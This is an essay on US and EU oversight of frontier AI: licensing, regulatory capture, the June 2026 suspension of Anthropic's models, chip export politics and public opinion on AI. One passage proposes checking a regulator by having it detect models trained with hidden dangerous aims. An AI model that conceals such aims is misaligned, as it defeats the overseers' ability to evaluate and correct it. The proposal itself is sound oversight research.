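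The EU AI Office can demand information from AI companies. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. Some requests concerned security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These check paperwork, so they are little evidence of whether the office can judge a dangerous model.

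The EU's technology chief told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office's safety unit has over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower count in July in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow hiring largely to the EU's fixed pay scales, which cannot compete with AI companies' salaries.

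### How companies could capture the agency

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to one company and costs 300 million people $5 a year each. The public loses more than the company gains, but the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will campaign over $5.

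An AI agency would also depend on the companies for knowledge. Its best recruits would often come from them and might hope to return. AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and CAISI's head of AI safety used to lead alignment research there. But excluding people with such backgrounds can disrupt an agency. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left three months later. IFP proposes to ease the shortage of money partly through a nonprofit foundation that could accept industry funds for some of CAISI's projects, but this would give companies another form of influence.

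AI companies have both supported and opposed regulation, so their lobbying does not fit the simple claim that they want licensing to keep out competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires the kind of safety framework the company already published, so the law would change little for Anthropic and put more pressure on less careful competitors.

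Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies gained influence by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. The interviews are informed opinion and cannot show how often capture happens, but they suggest that a captured agency might approve its favorite companies' models too easily and hinder everyone else.

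### What a license would cost small developers

Nobody knows what an AI training license would cost, but much of the cost would be the same for large and small companies. Suppose a license cost $20 million a year for staff, security and tests. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only from developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI, so $20 million would be at most 2 percent of their AI spending. The Sanders-Casar bill's threshold is a training run of 10^25 operations. Going by Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, such a run costs about $7 million, so the license would cost nearly three times as much as the training. For small developers, the threshold therefore matters more than whether lawmakers call the rule a license or an audit.

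Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence from another industry. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors, and the market for these suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

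Developers of open-weight models could not meet some license conditions however much they spent. A license might require them to monitor their users or withdraw a model after an incident, and they can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Without separate terms for open models, such conditions would amount to a ban on open release, and closed developers would no longer have to compete with those free models. An American license would not bind Chinese developers, so American businesses that wanted an open model might download a Chinese one. A regulator that considers open release of a powerful model too dangerous would accept these drawbacks, but it should have to say so rather than impose a ban indirectly through license conditions.

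### When the government is the danger

Politicians could use licensing power against companies they dislike, or sell approvals to companies they favor. In June 2026, the US government came close to a licensing system for finished models without Congress passing a law.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

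The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that companies now needed permission to release a frontier model.

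The government had some competent testers at CAISI, and they seem to have tested the model days before the order. But Transformer reports that their findings had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders.

Critics suspected that the order was retaliation. In January, the Pentagon had canceled a $200 million deal with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*. Lawfare notes that the government reportedly planned no such controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This does not prove retaliation, and OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with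 the government, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Because the order gave no detailed reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it was made for security or political reasons.

### What chip licensing has shown

The record of BIS, which has licensed chip exports for years, shows how politics can affect technical permits. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. In December, Trump said the government would take 25 percent of H200 sales to China.

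The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. In January 2026, Trump instead imposed a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. Chips bound for American data centers were exempt. The January export rule already required chips made in Taiwan to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, so the government could collect the tariff when they entered the United States.

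The nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May would have brought in $22 billion if all had been sold at an assumed price of $25,000 each. The government's share would have been $5.5 billion, about 29 times BIS's 2025 budget. BIS would not have kept the money, but a government that earns billions from approvals and nothing from refusals has a reason to approve, whatever its security experts advise. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

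The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is an example of political direction having the opposite effect. BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The White House may have corrected a BIS that had grown too close to the chip industry, or it may have overruled sound technical objections from its own experts. It is unclear from the press release which happened. The rule was stricter either way, so political control does not always help the industry. A licensing agency for AI training would face pressure from both directions, and the Sanders-Casar bill would add to it by letting a cabinet secretary change the compute threshold.

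### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

American drug regulators have shown that requiring proof can remove bad products. Before 1962, companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress then required evidence of effectiveness, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed drugs already on the market. It found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

The law's drawback was harder to see. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. He blamed the law for most of the decline, but fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. FDA reviewers could also compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, while AI testers have no second society without the model to use as a comparison.

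The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and licensed them until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave licensing to what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation in a commercial reactor accident. But critics count Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023, as the first reactor to go from application to operation entirely under the new commission. High interest rates, slow growth in electricity demand and badly managed construction also discouraged new reactors, so licensing does not explain the whole delay. CAISI's position resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, because its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote commerce. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed center "pro-innovation".

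A joint government and industry aviation group reported that the death rate on American commercial flights fell 83 percent in the ten years after 1998. Licensing accounts for only part of that drop, because the group relied heavily on airlines sharing their incident data.

Aviation also shows the risk of delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After one crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had the technical skill to see the danger but did not act on it in time.

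All three agencies learned from many similar cases. Aircraft of one type make thousands of flights and reactors run for decades, while developers replace a frontier model within months. Regulators can also ground an aircraft or recall a drug. An AI licensing agency would have less experience to draw on, and it could not recall an open-weight model once the weights were public.

### Safeguards, and how to test them

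A right of appeal would be the best protection against arbitrary orders. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export control law is a poor basis for such a process because Congress exempted it from the usual rules on public comment and court review of agency decisions. A training license would need its own law that requires written reasons for decisions, sets a deadline for a hearing and lets a judge see classified evidence.

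Fixed criteria would limit favoritism. The agency would publish which test results lead to which restrictions before it saw any company's model, and apply them to every developer above the threshold. Criteria can become outdated, and developers can learn to tailor their models to the tests, so the agency would have to revise the criteria on a schedule, not in the middle of a case.

An agency could also separate the people who test from the people who decide. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would have moved CAISI out of its parent institute and had it license private auditors. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer. Others want to write its duties into law, which would make it harder to abolish. Such a law would not by itself have kept Burns in the job, because a director whom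 a minister or secretary can dismiss at will can still lose the job in four days.

Governments could test the agency's competence before giving it power. Researchers could train 20 models with hidden dangerous abilities or aims, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask the agency to pick out the dangerous ones. If it found 18, its true detection rate would probably be between 68 and 99 percent. Developers would care just as much about how many ordinary models it wrongly rejected.

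Two separate panels could test the criteria by judging the same applications with the companies' names removed. If the panels disagreed often, the criteria would be leaving too much to personal judgment. If officials who knew the names then reached different decisions from both panels, that would be a reason to check for favoritism. Favoritism would be harder to detect from the record of real licenses, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a pattern of unfair refusals could take years to stand out from chance.

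## Does a better-informed public lead to better oversight?

Supporters of public education hope that voters will notice if a licensing agency grows too close to AI companies. They assume that people who learn about AI will want better oversight, that politicians will listen to them, and that better rules will follow. But most Americans already want more control over AI, even though they know little about it.

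### What people think and know

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of American adults. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

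Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, although Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. YouGov (2026) reports 71 percent in May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said AI was moving too quickly, even though the question was about its "use" instead of its development.

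Far fewer surveys test what people know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes one that asked 5,154 American adults in July 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48 percent right on average, about the same as guessing. Yet 59 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, and the same share wanted strict regulation. Among people who used AI every day, 82 percent said they understood it, but the average score was 49 percent. The researchers recruited people online rather than at random, so the exact figures may be off, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between confidence and knowledge.

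Frequent users are also more inclined to trust the companies. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 34 percent of Americans would trust their member of Congress more on AI regulation, 26 percent would trust an AI company's chief executive more, and 40 percent were not sure. Daily users preferred the executive, by 44 percent to 34 percent. This may be because people who trust the companies use their products more. Still, an education program that mainly teaches people to use AI could make them more confident without making them better judges of the industry.

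Surveys in other countries suggest that support for regulation depends on more than knowledge. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey in Germany. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to know about the European Union's planned rules, but their support for legal requirements depended mainly on their politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that people in Sweden who said they knew more about AI were less likely to belong to the group most skeptical that it would change society, though the Rutgers results are a reason to be wary of such self-ratings.

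*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI policies. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, but people can believe AI is risky without knowing how it works.

### How the alternatives change the answer

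Polls agree much less about what the government should do. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no rules, by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban, by 66 percent to 21. Similarly, 57 percent would ban a local data center rather than have it built without any AI rules, but only 38 percent would ban it rather than have it built with safeguards.

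An advocacy group can therefore find a majority for its own policy by leaving a more popular one out of its survey. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. Some of them would probably have chosen mandatory standards if that had been an option.

Support for caution does not always fall when a poll question mentions a drawback. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But some of the things people want may be incompatible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also wanted the United States to develop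 it faster than China. A politician could cite this poll for or against a pause.

Even whether the public seems optimistic or pessimistic about AI depends on the question. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults about AI's effect on the country over ten years, 17 percent expected it to be positive and 42 percent negative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that 42 percent of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39 percent more harmful. Its respondents also worried more about economic disruption than about losing control of AI.

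### Whether information changes minds

Short written arguments about AI risk have had little effect. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers showed each participant one of 11 arguments. Before and after reading it, participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

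In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate and seven raised it. One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that predicted only that AI would help to make music, and people found it about as compelling as the others. AI Impacts calls the survey small and casual, but the dummy is a useful check, because without it the researchers might have thought people were responding to the reasoning.

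A live event seems to have had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk about AI risk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Estimates changed less among people who already knew the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, though, and was already far more worried than the AI Impacts participants, whose median was 11 percent. People may also answer differently right after hearing a persuasive speaker.

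AI experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts became slightly more concerned after reading short pieces about AI safety, but the change was so small that it could have been due to chance.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), whose authors work in advocacy, reports a test with 1,063 people in which messages about harms close to home raised concern more than messages about extinction. A campaign that focuses on such harms might win more supporters for rules on jobs or children's safety than for supervision of training runs.

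Information can also help people keep the views they already have. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot tried to change participants' beliefs over at least three exchanges. Showing some participants a short, general warning first helped them resist. A government could give such warnings cheaply, but many people might not believe them. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies.

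It is unclear how long these effects last. AI Impacts asked for the second estimate straight after the argument. Studies of other subjects are mildly encouraging. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby report that opinion articles still influenced readers a month later, though less than at first.

### What deliberation changes

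People learn more from spending days on a subject than from reading a paragraph about it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that participants in deliberative polls often know more afterward, and that their average opinion often changes substantially. The two political sides can also move closer together on complicated policy questions.

South Korea used this method for a real decision in 2017, when its government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 percent to nearly 60 percent. The government then finished them, although the president had campaigned on stopping construction.

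But opposition also rose, from 28 percent to just over 40 percent, because about a third of the panel had started undecided. Among people who took a side, the share in favor rose only from 57 to 59 percent. Deliberation mainly helped undecided people make up their minds. It could do the same for AI, since many Americans do not know whom to trust on regulation.

Computer simulations are so far a poor substitute for real panels. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave AI agents the survey records of real Korean respondents and had them debate the reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

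Deliberation on AI has produced less useful evidence. Meta's 2023 poll surveyed more than 1,500 people in four countries, but its questions were about how chatbots should behave, not about oversight. The Swiss assembly had 40 members and produced recommendations, which do not show how far deliberation would change a whole population's views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a deliberative poll measures what a hypothetical, better-informed public would want. Politicians, however, answer to the actual public. The Korean result mattered because the government had promised in advance to respect it.

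### What voters did in November 2026

In an NBC exit poll after the midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Because the question combined AI with data centers, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could give the same answer. Voters also did not have to rank their concerns. In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin that required a ranking, data centers came below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

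Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and by every count the industry lost almost everywhere. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states, with 40 results in favor of new limits or requirements. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a tracker that listed 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives 47. Part of the difference may come from places like Wilmington, Ohio, which voted on four zoning changes at once. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports at least 50, but for the whole year.

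Few of these voters seem to have been thinking mainly about control of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life (including noise) in 15 percent, broad distrust of AI or the industry in 13 percent, and utility costs in 10 percent. In Ohio, people told a reporter that they worried about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Still, views of AI play some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed having a data center nearby.

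The measures will do little to supervise AI. The most common kind limits a site's electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's B200 chips needs about 29 megawatts. At 25 megawatts, the same run would take about 104 days. A power cap also does not require the developer to test the model or report incidents. State law protects many projects that already have approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments.

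The votes do show that the side that spends more can still lose. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Elon Musk spent $474 million backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, but the Democrats won both chambers.

It is harder to show that AI decided any race for Congress. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* makes a good case for New Jersey's 2nd district. Representative Jeff Van Drew had won there by 17 points in 2024. He supported an unpopular data center, withdrew his support, and lost by three points. But Democrats gained across the country, and their House campaign committee spent $1.5 million on that race.

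### How far politicians follow opinion

After the election, Congress moved first on electricity. Crowell & Moring report that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the costs of supplying data centers. No frontier safety bill had advanced that far by early December. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. The chip bills did advance, helped by the scandal at Nvidia.

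Trump's veto is a larger obstacle. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override it, even if every Democrat agreed.

Popular proposals often fail for less visible reasons. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the federal government did on 1,779 policy questions. When 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43 percent of the time. After they accounted for the wishes of wealthy people and organized interest groups, the average citizen's opinion had almost no independent effect. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine questions in ten, and that when they disagreed, the middle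 class still got its way nearly half the time.

California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, shows how lobbyists can use polls. The AI Policy Institute reported 70 percent support for the bill shortly before the governor vetoed it in 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll with different wording that found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. A governor who wanted to veto the bill could cite the Chamber's poll. Voters who understood the bill better might have been less swayed by the wording, which is one practical argument for public education.

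Politicians sometimes change their votes when they learn what their own voters think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people across New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave the local results to half the state's House members, chosen at random. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The experiment covered one simple bill, and no industry comparable to AI was lobbying hard against it.

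### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement, which some AI campaigners take as their model, won widespread support. In 1982, freeze proposals passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the resolution was not binding, and within weeks the House voted to fund a new missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In the 1984 presidential election, Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

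Opinion on the nuclear freeze, like opinion on AI, depended on the conditions attached. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favored a freeze, but most opposed one if the Soviet Union would come out ahead or if either side could cheat undetected. Support for an AI pause has the same weakness, so better ways to verify an agreement might win more support than further warnings about the danger.

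Some historians think the movement succeeded indirectly. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that public pressure pushed Reagan toward arms control. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze. But Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, before the American movement peaked, and the agreement also required large concessions from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's admirers credit his military buildup rather than public pressure.

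Information also had effects that its suppliers did not plan. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and surveys found little change in their opinions. The film may have mattered more for its effect on Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

The freeze suggests that a campaign on AI can win ballot measures and a symbolic vote within about three years and still not get its policy adopted. Such a campaign may make leaders more willing to negotiate, but only if the other country is willing too.

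### When informed people choose badly

A public that gets its way may still choose the wrong policy. Germans argued about nuclear power for decades before their government decided in 2011 to close the country's reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Supporters of the closures can reply that this estimate leaves out rare accidents and long-lived waste, which they also cared about. The South Korean panel weighed similar concerns and chose to finish its reactors.

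People can also worry about the wrong things. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked environmental problems by the danger they posed. The agency's spending matched public opinion better than it matched the experts' ranking. The public worried most about chemical waste dumps, while the experts thought indoor air pollution was more dangerous. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people care whether a danger is voluntary, familiar and controllable as well as how many it kills, so their disagreement with experts is not simply ignorance. By those standards, losing control of AI would worry the public even if experts thought it unlikely.

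Public attention to data centers could be the same kind of mistake. The opposite worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. People can worry about both, but Congress may not have time to address both.

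It is also unclear which AI risks are minor. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts on 18 possible harms. The voters considered such harms more likely and more serious than the experts did, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes. Either the voters overestimated the risks or the experts underestimated them, and the break-ins of 2026 have made the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2024.

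More knowledge can also divide people. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 Americans for *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012). Those who knew more science and were better with numbers disagreed more about climate change, because each side used its skill to defend its own view. So far, AI has largely not divided the public in this way. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. But in less than two years, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. An education campaign would probably work better before the parties adopt fixed positions.

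### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test whether a better-informed public leads to better oversight by following the same people and the same bills over time. They would divide a random sample of voters into three groups. The first would receive nothing, the second would get balanced materials about AI, and the third would get the materials and a weekend of discussion. At the start, immediately after the weekend and a year later, everyone would take a factual test and choose among policies with stated costs.

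Researchers need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on a yes-or-no question. Cornell researchers have registered a smaller experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 participants and 250 in each main group. At that size, the smallest difference they could reliably detect on such a question is about 12 or 13 points.

To find out whether politicians respond, researchers could adapt the New Mexico experiment. In several states with AI bills pending, they would send half the legislators the opinions of the informed group and the other half the opinions of the group that received no information. If both halves voted alike, the information would have made no difference to policy, even if it had changed voters' minds. One state would not be enough, because a chamber has few members and they talk to one another.

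Judging whether the laws were better is the hardest part, and that work would have to begin before anyone voted. Supporters and opponents of regulation would agree on tests, such as whether a law would have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in within days and how much compliance would cost a small developer. Judges would score each bill without knowing which group of voters preferred it. Two years later, the researchers would compare the scores with actual incidents and costs.

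If informed voters wanted different rules from uninformed voters a year later, their legislators listened, and those rules scored better, the case for public education would be strong. If both groups wanted the same rules, campaigners would do better to organize the majority that already exists.
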